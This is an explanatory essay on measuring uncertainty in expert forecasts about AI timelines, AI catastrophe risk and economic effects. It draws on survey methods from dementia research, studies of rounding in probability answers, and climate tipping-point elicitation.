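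The split depends on parts of the curves that the experts never described. Half of each expert's probability lies outside the 25th and 75th percentiles, and variance gives most weight to the values furthest from the mean. For example, if an expert answers 9%, 18% and 28%, the top quarter of their probability might be spread evenly between 28% and 40%, or between 28% and 100%. If the other three quarters are also spread evenly between the stated values, the variance is nearly five times as large in the second case, with the same three answers. The shape of the beta distribution determines how the probability is spread in the tails, without further input from the expert. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails, so they also publish the raw answers.

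### The same split for the economy

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) applied the same law to forecasts of the American economy. Respondents, who included academic economists, people at AI companies and policy researchers, gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A fifth of the probability lies outside that range, compared with half for a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Respondents forecast each quantity twice, once without conditions and once assuming rapid AI progress. They also gave the chance of rapid progress, so the researchers could work out how much of the variance comes from not knowing how fast AI will improve.

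The difference between rapid and slower AI progress accounts for only about 5% of the variance in the experts' forecasts of economic growth in 2030, and about 4% of the variance in their forecasts of the share of adults in the labor force in 2050. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

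Within-person uncertainty makes up about 84% of the variance for growth in 2030, but only 48% for the labor force in 2050. The first figure doesn't show that experts know especially little about AI and growth, because growth also depends on recessions, wars and interest rates, and an economist could know those odds quite well. LEAP's ranges mix this kind of uncertainty with ambiguity, and the numbers alone don't separate the two. Some experts describe ambiguity in their written reasons. One wrote of "the ambivalence I feel between competing narratives", one narrative being that people have overhyped AI and the other that people are too attached to the idea that intelligence is uniquely human.

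### No ranges for the largest risks

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

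The experts gave a range for the date but not for the 80%. They might all be sure of 80%, or each might be torn between 60% and 99%. The condition also makes the dates easy to misread, especially 2050, the one most likely to appear in headlines. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches one half some years after 2050.

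The ninth wave, on catastrophes, has the same gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Each figure is a single number, and the institute did not measure how unsure experts were of these probabilities. In the same wave, it did measure how unsure they were about when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, by collecting 25%, 50% and 75% dates.

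The two scenarios offer a partial substitute. An expert who answers 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress has shown how their estimate would change if they learned how fast AI had progressed. This measures how resilient the estimate is to that one fact. The published figures are medians, but the institute has both answers from each person and could report how far apart they are. Experts could still be very unsure of the 10% after learning that progress had been rapid, and the panel does not measure that doubt.

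Asking the same people again gives another measure of their uncertainty. In the first and eighth waves, about nine months apart, panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Of those who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one and 11% fell by more than one. The scale runs only from 5 to 10, so a shift of one level is quite large, and many of the 74% may have changed their minds a good deal. About a quarter of the panelists clearly did, though the average forecast among experts rose by only 0.2 levels.

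### Forecasting what colleagues will say

The AGI question was about what panelists will agree on, because the institute needs a way to settle who was right. The institute used the same approach in the first wave, when it described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

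Outside readers pointed out that the chance of rapid progress is different from the percentage of panelists expected to say it happened. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of panelists to say it happened if it does, and 20% to say so if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the percentage is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20%, which is 34%. Someone who read her 34% as the chance of rapid progress would overstate it by 14 points. At least one superforecaster admitted giving the chance of rapid progress instead, so the average probably mixes answers to two questions.

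The institute corrected the wording of its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress. It defended the format, arguing that researchers can score a forecast of the panel's verdict but not a forecast of something as loosely defined as rapid progress. The defense is reasonable, but the format adds a second source of doubt to every answer, because an expert may be sure about AI and unsure about colleagues. The critics suggested asking experts for both their own probability and their forecast of the panel's verdict, which would take little extra time and show how far the two differ.

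The problem probably matters less for the 80% chance of AGI before 2100, since most people who expect AGI this century would also expect a majority to have noticed by then. It may matter more for the dates, because panelists could take years to agree. Careful definitions don't prevent every misreading. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools from their analysis because forecasters interpreted it in opposite ways.

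### One person's range and a group's medians

A few forecasters publish much fuller accounts of their own uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195, a span of 168 years. Lifland's 10% and 90% dates were 2028 and 2165, a span of 137 years.

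For comparison, the organizers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the AI safety leaders attending it in February 2026. They asked for the year by which AGI, defined as AI that can automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, would have a 50% chance of existing. The median of the 59 published answers was 2033. The middle half ran from 2031 to 2036, and all of them fell between 2027 and 2045.

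The leaders' answers cover 18 years and Kokotajlo's range covers 168, but this doesn't mean that the leaders were more confident than Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's range is for superintelligence, which should come later than AGI. More importantly, the 18 years are the spread of the leaders' 50% dates, and a person with a 50% date of 2033 still puts half of their probability on later years. The organizers also asked for a 25% date (the median was 2030) but not for a 75% or 90% date, so they missed the late end of each person's distribution, where Kokotajlo and Lifland have most of their uncertainty. Someone who took 2031 to 2036 as the period in which these leaders expect AGI would greatly underestimate how unsure they are.

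Journalists made a similar mistake with *AI 2027*. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland objects to articles implying that the forecasters had been confident of 2027, and says that "we certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year". The same post lists Lifland's and Kokotajlo's past median dates for AGI. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. Kokotajlo's was about 2050 in early 2020, 2027 from late 2022 and the end of 2030 in January 2026. Medians that move by decades within a few years suggest low resilience, and the wide ranges are consistent with that.

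By mid-2026 both had become somewhat more confident. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when AI will replace human programmers at a leading company, using three methods that rely on different data. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave basically the same answer. A third member of the team thought their model's 70% chance of this happening by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%, partly to allow for things the model leaves out. The team also decided that its future forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption rules out delays caused by governments, so a narrower range after the change may come from the narrower question rather than from greater confidence.

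### Forecasts that events have tested

In the panel's second wave, in August and September 2025, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by then. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, more than four years before the end of 2030.

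The proof alone does not settle the forecast. Under the criteria in the report by Murphy and colleagues, the answer is yes only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, a majority of five expert mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely without AI. The criteria don't mention the prize itself, whose rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. A prize for the proof therefore cannot come before late 2028, after the 2027 deadline but about two years before the 2030 one.

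Many experts with low forecasts had relied on the two-year rule and considered the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible, whatever AI achieved. Others disagreed about how much help counts as substantial. An expert could therefore have thought a proof quite likely and still have answered 5%. These differences over rules and wording partly explain the wide spread for 2030, where a quarter of experts gave 10% or less and a quarter gave 50% or more.

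If the Clay Institute confirms the result, an expert who answered 20% will receive a Brier penalty of 0.64 and one who answered 50% a penalty of 0.25. But events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so a single surprise isn't strong evidence that 20% was a bad estimate. The result also won't show whether an expert was sure of 20% or torn between 5% and 35%. Researchers would need many resolved questions to judge the probabilities, and they would have to ask the experts separately how firmly they held them.

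Strict criteria can also exclude an event that many people would count. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered foreigners' access to two Anthropic models suspended. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

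Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, have produced results sooner, and several scores have been above the median forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in the fourth wave, which closed on December 20, 2025, expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the wave closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a few lucky solutions can change the score a lot. But the institute reports that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

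In the eighth wave, experts forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the predicted increase had occurred in under three weeks, with more than seven months of the forecast period left.

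An expert's median can prove too low even if they judged their own uncertainty well. Someone who gave 14% as the median for the programming test might have given 35% as the 75th percentile, and then GPT-5.2's score would be an ordinary result within their range. People tend to state ranges that are too narrow. To check whether the panel did, the institute would have to count how often results fall between each expert's 25th and 75th percentiles, which should be half the time. The institute has the answers to do this, and the count will mean more as more questions resolve. Forecasters also sometimes guess too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses forecasts that overshot, and finds little reason for forecasters as a whole to change their views because of them.

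The same author explains why two experts can react differently to the same benchmark result. People who expect human-level AI before 2030 tend to forecast higher scores, but someone can expect it later because they don't think benchmarks are a good measure of progress towards it. A surprising score should hardly move that person's date. An expert who relies on benchmarks and was sure of slow progress has more reason to reconsider. Since the institute plans to repeat questions once a year, it could compare how far each group's dates move after a surprising result.

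## Surveys that let people answer with a range

Neither the AI Impacts surveys nor LEAP collected a range around the probability of a catastrophe. Economists who survey households and firms have collected ranges around probabilities, and their questions are short enough to copy. In the most detailed attempt, *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) asked about dementia, partly because they expected people to be unsure of the odds. Online tools estimate a person's risk of breast cancer or heart disease, but nothing similar existed for dementia, so healthy people had to rely on whatever they knew.

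### Exact, rounded or a range

The Health and Retirement Study interviews a national sample of Americans aged 50 and over every two years. Since 2002 it has consistently used a scale from 0 to 100 percent for questions about future events. In 2016, Giustinelli and colleagues added a short module for a random subsample of 1,293 people who lived outside nursing homes and had no dementia diagnosis. They dropped 38 people whose answers were illogical, leaving 1,255.

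The interviewer explained what dementia is and asked, "what is the percent chance that you will develop dementia sometime in the future?" The interviewer then told people who gave a number that some answers are exact and others are rounded or approximate, and asked which theirs was. Those who had rounded could then give an exact percentage or, if they were uncertain about the chances, a range such as "between 30 and 40 percent". People who answered "don't know" could also give a range if they confirmed that they were uncertain. A few people gave a range straight away, and the interviewer then asked them for a single number.

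| First answer | People | Exact number | Rounded, then a precise number | Range, or uncertain of the chances | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,255 | 35% | 14% | 47% | 4% |
| 0% | 206 | 73% | 8% | 16% | 3% |
| 50% | 233 | 28% | 24% | 48% | 1% |
| Anything else, including a range or "don't know" | 816 | 27% | 13% | 54% | 6% |

Nearly half of the respondents had no precise probability in mind. Almost a third of those who did have one had rounded it at first. Only 6.5% of the sample gave a range before the interviewer offered that option, so a standard survey would have recorded most of the others as having a single number in mind.

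The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and the widest tenth of ranges covered 80 points or more. Only 2% of those who gave a range used the whole scale from 0% to 100%. Half of the ranges started at 0%, and the median upper end was 40%. Medical researchers' estimates of the lifetime risk for comparable groups also vary widely, from 14% to 37%, depending on the study and on people's age and sex.

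Two results are evidence against the idea that people gave wide ranges because they were confused or made little effort. More educated people were less likely to round and more likely to give a range. Scores on a cognitive test did not predict who gave a range, but among people who gave one, those with higher scores gave ranges almost 7 points wider.

The module also tests whether ranges reflect missing information. Each person estimated the chance of either buying insurance for long-term care or entering a nursing home. They then estimated it again, first supposing they knew they would not develop dementia and then supposing they knew they would. For buying insurance, the share with imprecise probabilities fell from 42% to 25% without dementia and 17% with it. For entering a nursing home, it fell from 46% to 27% and 25%. Much of the imprecision therefore came from not knowing whether they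 would develop dementia.

Part of the fall may occur because the insurance question is easy for someone who knows they will develop dementia. They may answer 0% or 100%, and people who answered 0% to the dementia question mostly called their answer exact. The method would still suit AI surveys well. LEAP's experts already give one probability of catastrophe for slow AI progress and another for rapid progress. If they added a range to each, the institute could see how much of their doubt about the risk would remain once they knew how fast AI had progressed.

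### First answers and second thoughts

Among the 180 people who moved from a rounded number to a precise one, about a third repeated the same number, while others changed it a good deal. The eight people whose precise answer was 0% had first answered 16% on average, and the twelve whose precise answer was 80% had first answered 62%. Giustinelli and colleagues conclude that quick answers tend to overstate small probabilities and understate large ones. These groups are tiny and the margins of error very wide, so the dementia data alone are weak evidence for the pattern.

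Among people who gave a number and then a range, 31% gave a range that did not contain the number they had just given, and for 15% the number was more than 10 points outside the range. Only 11% had first given the midpoint, so people were not simply adding a margin to their number. Of the 78 people who gave the range first, 91% then chose a number inside it.

The difference suggests that the follow-up questions made people think again. Giustinelli and colleagues treat the later answer as the true belief, but acknowledge that they cannot observe what respondents were thinking. The questions could instead have changed people's beliefs. The researchers suggest a randomized test in which some people choose between a number and a range from the start and others answer the follow-up questions. Offering the choice directly is quicker, but people then answer with their first reaction.

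### When the range changes a decision

Giustinelli and colleagues use long-term care insurance to show how a single number can lead a researcher to predict the wrong decision. In a simplified version of their example, with invented prices, a policy costs $50,000, care without it costs $200,000, and the buyer cares only about money. Someone with a single probability of dementia should buy if it is above 25%, because 25% of $200,000 is $50,000.

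The median answers of the people in the study who gave ranges were 30% at first and then a range of 0% to 40%. A researcher who sees only the 30% will predict that a person with these answers buys the policy. The person's actual choice depends on how they handle the range, and decision theorists have proposed several rules for doing so.

Under the maximin rule, the person picks the option whose worst case is least bad. Without insurance, the worst case is a 40% chance of dementia, with an expected cost of $80,000. That is more than the policy's $50,000 price, so the person buys it. The researcher predicts this correctly, but only by luck. If the policy cost $70,000, the threshold for buying would be a 35% chance of dementia, so the researcher would predict no purchase, but the person would still buy.

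Under the minimax-regret rule, the person compares how much worse each option could turn out than the other. If the chance of dementia is 0%, buying the policy wastes $50,000. If it is 40%, going without costs $30,000 more on average than buying. Buying has the larger possible regret, so the person goes without. In this problem the rule amounts to using the midpoint of the range, 20%, and the prediction based on 30% is wrong.

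People's plans to buy insurance give some evidence for this. Among uninsured people who gave a precise probability of dementia, each extra percentage point went with an extra 0.15 points on their stated chance of buying insurance (standard error 0.06). Among those who gave ranges, the first answers showed no relationship (−0.02, standard error 0.08). When Giustinelli and colleagues instead used the upper end of the range, as the maximin rule implies, the figure was between 0.12 and 0.19. The estimates are rough and concern what people expected to buy, not what they bought, but they suggest that a range can contain information about a decision that the first answer lacks.

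The same problem would arise for AI policy. Two officials may each put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, one with a range of 4% to 6% and the other with a range of 0% to 30%. If both follow the maximin rule, the second will accept far more costly precautions than the first.

### The heap at 50%

Most surveys have no follow-up questions, so researchers have looked for signs of doubt in the answers. Percentage answers cluster at multiples of 10 and 5, and especially at 50. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, and some people rounded more than others. A person may round because their belief is vague, or to keep the conversation simple even though their belief is precise.

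How often people answer exactly 50% depends heavily on the question. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, counted responses to every question about future events asked between 2002 and 2014. The share of responses that were exactly 50% was 34% for whether the stock market would rise over the next year, 31% for whether health would limit a person's work in the next ten years, 23% for whether the United States would have an economic depression, 6% for whether people would work for pay in the future, and 4% for whether they would receive an inheritance.

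When someone gives a 50% chance that the stock market will rise, they may have no idea, or they may believe that it is about as likely to fall as to rise. Some researchers have proposed that many respondents use 50% to mean "no idea". This may seem plausible for the stock market, since people know less about it than about their own plans and families.

In the dementia module, people who said 50% could then give a range. Of these, 48% had imprecise probabilities, compared with 54% of people whose first answer was neither 0% nor 50% (see table). The second group includes everyone who gave a range at once or didn't know, and without them the two shares are about equal. The median range was 20 points wide in both groups. Answers of 50% are rounded more often, but they don't identify the people who are least sure of the odds. Counting them in an AI survey would therefore be a poor way to measure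 ambiguity.

### Inferring a range from other answers

Manski and Molinari instead use all of a person's answers to infer how that person rounds. A single 30% could be exact or very rough. But if the same person has also answered 10%, 70% and 80%, and all their answers are multiples of 10, they probably round to the nearest 10. Their 30% could then stand for any belief between 25% and 35%. If someone only ever answers 0%, 50% or 100%, their 50% could stand for anything between 25% and 75%.

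Giustinelli and colleagues refined this method in 2018, using an average of 107 answers from each person. They found that about half of respondents were more precise near the ends of the scale than in the middle, while only about 5% showed the reverse. For example, someone may distinguish 2% from 5% but not 42% from 45%. The researchers therefore estimate how much each person rounds separately for the middle of the scale (25% to 75%) and for the two tails.

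Suppose a person answers four questions about their finances with 5%, 30%, 60% and 85%. The two answers in the tails are multiples of 5, so the method replaces 5% with a range of 2.5% to 7.5% and 85% with 82.5% to 87.5%. The two in the middle are multiples of 10, so 30% becomes 25% to 35% and 60% becomes 55% to 65%. The 2010 rule would have classed the person as rounding to the nearest 5 everywhere, because of the answers of 5% and 85%, and given 30% a range of only 27.5% to 32.5%.

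The newer method also requires at least two precise answers before it treats someone as a precise respondent. The researchers would rather infer a range that is too wide than one that is too narrow, because a narrow range may exclude the person's belief. Rounding habits are fairly stable. From one survey to the next, about 80% of people stayed in the same rounding category or moved to a neighboring one, and the share was 78% between 2002 and 2014.

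Researchers who ignore rounding can misjudge how beliefs affect behavior. When two people round to the nearest multiple of 25%, one who believes 37% will report 25%, and one who believes 38% will report 50%. If the two behave almost identically, a researcher will conclude that beliefs hardly affect behavior. Two others who believe 40% and 60% will both report 50%, so any difference in their behavior will seem unrelated to their beliefs.

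An inferred range measures how coarsely a person reports, which is not the same as how unsure they are. Giustinelli and colleagues built the method by assuming that each person has a precise belief and rounds it. Their dementia data suggest that the method would often understate ambiguity. A person who rounds to the nearest 10 gets a range 10 points wide, half as wide as the median range people gave when they had the option. The researchers write that if people round because they know little, it is better to let them give a range.

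The method also needs many answers from each person. The AI Impacts surveys are a poor fit because each researcher gives only a limited number of probabilities. LEAP is more promising because its panelists answer new questions every month, many of them in percentages. The institute could use those answers to estimate how coarsely each expert rounds. For one-off estimates of extinction risk, asking a follow-up question would be simpler.

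### Managers who know their own business

Dementia is unfamiliar to most people, and they have little practice estimating its probability, but managers who forecast sales find out every few months how their forecasts turned out. To find out whether such managers think in single probabilities, Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty is More Than Risk*, added a question to an established survey of German businesses. They asked executives at manufacturing firms how likely sales were to grow in the next quarter. Bachmann and colleagues (2022) explain that earlier surveys of firms asked for probabilities and so treated all uncertainty as risk in Frank Knight's sense. Their own survey let managers answer with either a single probability or a range.

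Over five years, managers at 76% of firms gave a range at least once when answering a routine question about their own company. Ranges are therefore not limited to unprecedented events or to people who find percentages difficult.

The 76% counts managers who gave a range at least once, so the share who were unsure of the odds at any one time could be much smaller. If every firm had a 7% chance of giving a range in each quarter, independently of its earlier answers, about 76% would do so at least once in twenty quarters. At the other extreme, 76% of firms might give a range every time and the rest never. The range would be an occasional response in the first case, perhaps to an unusual quarter, and a fixed habit of the manager or the firm in the second.

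If an expert gives ranges out of habit, a wide range mostly reflects the expert. But if the use of ranges depends on conditions, an expert's switch from a number to a range is a sign that something has made the odds harder to judge. Telling these apart requires questioning the same respondents repeatedly, as in the German survey. LEAP could do the same for AI, for example to find out whether experts switch to ranges after a surprising benchmark score.

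Experts will give probability ranges for events without precedent, as climate scientists have done for tipping points. Rewarding them for honest ranges is harder and leads back to betting tasks, though Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026) suggest that their method of measuring beliefs could give stated ranges a basis in behavior.

### The pull toward the middle

Rounding moves an answer a few points up or down, but another effect of doubt moves answers in a predictable direction. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) studied how people's answers change when they are unsure that they have worked out the best one. In one set of experiments, participants knew how many balls of each color two bags contained and how likely the experimenter was to have chosen each bag. They saw some balls drawn from the chosen bag and estimated the probability that it was each of the two.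 The researchers could compare these estimates with the correct answer, which follows from probability theory. Participants also stated how certain they were that their answer was close to the best one.

The less certain people were, the closer their answers were to 50%, whichever bag the evidence favored. Enke and Graeber found the same pattern when people valued lottery tickets and when they estimated economic variables, such as incomes and inflation. With lottery tickets, the less certain people gave too much weight to small chances of winning and too little to the difference between a large chance and a certainty. When the researchers made the problems more complex, people became less certain and their answers moved further toward the middle, so differences between careful and careless participants cannot explain the whole effect.

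A simple way to describe the pull is as a weighted average. Suppose a person's own reasoning gives a probability *p*, but they trust that reasoning only with weight *w* and give the rest of the weight to a middle value *m*. They then report:

*w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × *m*

If people give 90% weight (*w*) to their own reasoning and the remaining 10% to a default estimate of 50% (*m*), a person whose reasoning leads to 90% will report 86%, which is a minor difference. A person whose reasoning leads to 0.1% will report 5.1%, about fifty times too high. Small risks have much more room to move up than down, so even slight doubt can greatly inflate them.

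The result is almost exactly the 5% that AI researchers give as the median chance of extinction. That doesn't show that they believe 0.1%, since the 90% weight was arbitrary. But it weakens Katja Grace's defense of the figure, which is that people with a tiny estimate would round it to 0% or 1%. A person who doubts their own reasoning and moves their estimate toward the middle could arrive at 5%, or even 10%, without rounding.

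The middle value may also depend on how many outcomes the question lists. Someone with no idea what will happen may start from 50% when asked whether an event will occur, but from 20% for each outcome when asked to divide 100% among five. That would help explain why the AI Impacts question with five outcomes produced a lower mean than the direct questions about extinction.

In the same survey, the researchers who had thought most about AI gave somewhat higher figures than the others. This is evidence against the idea that doubt inflates small risks, because more thought should have made them surer of their reasoning and so lowered their figures. But they may have thought more without becoming any surer.

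Unlike the AI surveys, the dementia study recorded both a first answer and whether the person considered it exact. The median first answer was 15% among people who called it exact, 30% among those who later gave a range, and 40% among those who had rounded a precise belief. This pattern would appear if inexact answers were pulled toward 50%, but people with good reason to fear dementia may also be less sure of their odds than people who think they are safe.

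An AI survey could make the same comparison for extinction by adding two follow-up questions. If experts who call their 5% exact keep it, while most of those who say they approximated lower it to 1% or less when they reconsider, the median of 5% would overstate the probability AI researchers believe. If the second group instead gives ranges such as 1% to 30%, the median would hide a lot of ambiguity.

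## Climate scientists' ranges for tipping points

AI experts have no past AI catastrophe on which to base their probabilities. The closest precedent for their task is a survey about climate tipping points, where a small further rise in temperature could set off a very large change. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked specialists for the probability of five such changes. They let the specialists answer with ranges because they thought data and understanding were too poor to expect exact numbers.

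### Five events and three levels of warming

Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 scientists each completed a computer questionnaire. They chose which events to judge and rated their own expertise on each. Kriegler and colleagues defined every event by its end state.

| Event | End state | Gave a range | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic overturning circulation reorganizes | A key flow of deep water falls by at least 80% | 16 | 6 |
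| Greenland ice sheet melts | Greenland is largely ice-free | 13 | 2 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrates | West Antarctica becomes an archipelago | 14 | 1 |
| Amazon rainforest dies back | At least half of today's area becomes seasonal forest, savanna or grassland | 10 | 4 |
| El Niño becomes more persistent | Average conditions in the Pacific shift toward El Niño | 10 | 4 |

Nine of the 52 gave no probabilities, which left 43. Some who declined thought it inappropriate to put a probability on the event, and others did not think the event would be dangerous. Their reasons included that the event was remote or that model results were inconclusive. Excluding people who consider an event remote probably makes the remaining answers look more worrying, though forcing them to invent a number would not have been much better.

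Ice sheets can take many centuries to melt, so the questions were about triggering an event, meaning starting it or making its start inevitable. Each expert answered for three scenarios of warming through 2200, relative to 2000: low (under 2 °C), medium (2 to 4 °C) and high (above 4 °C).

Experts gave their ranges in steps. They first said whether the event was more likely to be triggered than not. Next they ruled out verbal labels, such as "very unlikely", that conflicted with their belief. Then they gave a cautious lower and upper probability. An expert who thought the event less likely than not to be triggered, but ruled out "very unlikely", might have given a range of 15% to 45%. The program checked the answers for consistency, and experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results. Kriegler and colleagues designed the steps to reduce overconfidence.

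They also defined the ends of a range using a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. The lower probability is the most the expert would pay for the bet, and the upper probability is the least the expert would accept for selling it. Someone with a range of 10% to 60% would buy at 10 cents or less, sell at 60 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between. The questionnaire asked for the bounds directly, so some experts may have interpreted them more loosely.

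A third of the ranges covered at least 50 percentage points, and some covered nearly the whole scale. Ranges from the "core experts", mostly those who rated their own expertise highest on the event in question, were no narrower, with 38% at least 50 points wide.

Some of the width of these ranges comes from the scenarios rather than from ambiguity. Suppose an expert is certain that the Greenland ice sheet starts to melt irreversibly at 3 °C of warming. The medium scenario includes paths that stay below 3 °C and paths that exceed it, so even this expert could give a range of 0% to 100%.

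Asking about a dramatic event can make people think it possible, so an expert who has to give a single probability may feel it should be above zero. A range also lets the expert express concern through the upper end and doubt through a lower end of zero. Experts gave a lower end of zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium warming and 10% for high warming.

### From many ranges to one lower bound

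The study's best-known result is that the chance of triggering at least one of the five events is at least 16% under medium warming and at least 56% under high warming. These figures did not require the experts to agree on a best estimate, and they were never asked for one in the questionnaire.

The calculation starts with a single event. Suppose four experts put its probability at 0–30%, 10–40%, 20–70% and 50–90%. With equal weights, the average of the lower ends is 20%. But equal weights are hard to justify when nobody knows whose judgement is best, so Kriegler and colleagues also let each expert's weight vary from zero to twice the equal share. With four experts, each weight can be 0% to 50%, and the weights must add up to 100%. The most skeptical choice puts half the weight on the expert who said 0% and half on the one who said 10%, which gives 5%. Anyone who accepts those limits on the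 weights must therefore accept a lower bound of at least 5%, however much they trust the skeptics.

Taking the lowest of the four answers would have been simpler, but a single expert whose range started at zero would then bring the bound down to zero. Under the method with varying weights, about half of the experts would have to give zero for that to happen.

The next step combines events. Suppose two events each have a lower bound of 20%. The chance of at least one is not 40%, because the two might happen together. If they always did, it would be only 20%. A higher bound therefore requires a limit on how strongly one event promotes the other. Kriegler and colleagues asked the experts for this too, as a range for the factor by which triggering one event would change the probability of another. If the first event at most doubles the chance of the second, the chance of both is at most 2 × 20%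 × 20%, or 8%. The chance of at least one is then at least:

20% + 20% − 8% = 32%

If the events were independent, the probability would be 36%. Events that reinforce each other are more likely to happen together, which lowers the bound. The real calculation uses the same reasoning but has to account for five events and the order in which they happen.

| Warming | Chance of at least one event, equal weights | Chance of at least one event, weights from zero to double |
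|---|---|---|
| Low | At least 10% | At least 0% |
| Medium | At least 36% | At least 16% |
| High | At least 69% | At least 56% |

Kriegler and colleagues featured the more cautious figures in the right-hand column. As a check, they also picked one core expert's range for each event, in many different combinations, and calculated the resulting range for the probability that at least one event would occur. The cautious range contained at least 96% of these results. Its upper bound was 100% in nearly every case, so it gave almost no information about how high the probability could be.

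The bounds summarize what the experts believed, so they would be too high if the experts were collectively too worried. People who volunteered for the survey may have been more concerned than their colleagues. It is somewhat reassuring that Zickfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier interviews with 12 scientists about the Atlantic circulation, though five of the 12 also took part in the later survey.

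A table of medians would have left out most of this information. The midpoints of the four invented ranges are 15%, 25%, 45% and 70%, so their median is 35%. If all four experts had answered 34–36%, the median would also be 35%, but the lower bound would be 34% instead of 5%. Medians also hide splits between groups of experts, and might well describe neither group's view. On El Niño under high warming, for example, some experts relied on comparisons of climate models that showed no consistent trend, while others trusted the subset of models that best reproduced the tropical Pacific, which predicted a change.

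Kriegler and colleagues conclude that experts can be very unsure of an event's probability without considering the event remote. For high warming, most experts put even the lower end of their range at 10% or more for every event, and at 50% or more for Greenland and the Amazon. Without the lower ends, readers could also easily have dismissed the events as improbable because the experts were so unsure of them.

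### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses words for the same purpose. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which Kriegler co-wrote, describes two scales. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities, so "very likely" means 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66% and "very unlikely" 0–10%. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good and consistent the evidence is and how much the experts agree.

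"Very unlikely" describes the event's probability, while "low confidence" describes the basis for that judgement. In Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, rising confidence closely corresponds to falling ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense. Surveys on AI risk leave out this confidence rating.

Under the guidance, authors should state a probability only when their confidence is high or very high, and they need not then mention the confidence. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should describe both and give no probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, but survey respondents who answer 50% have no such rule.

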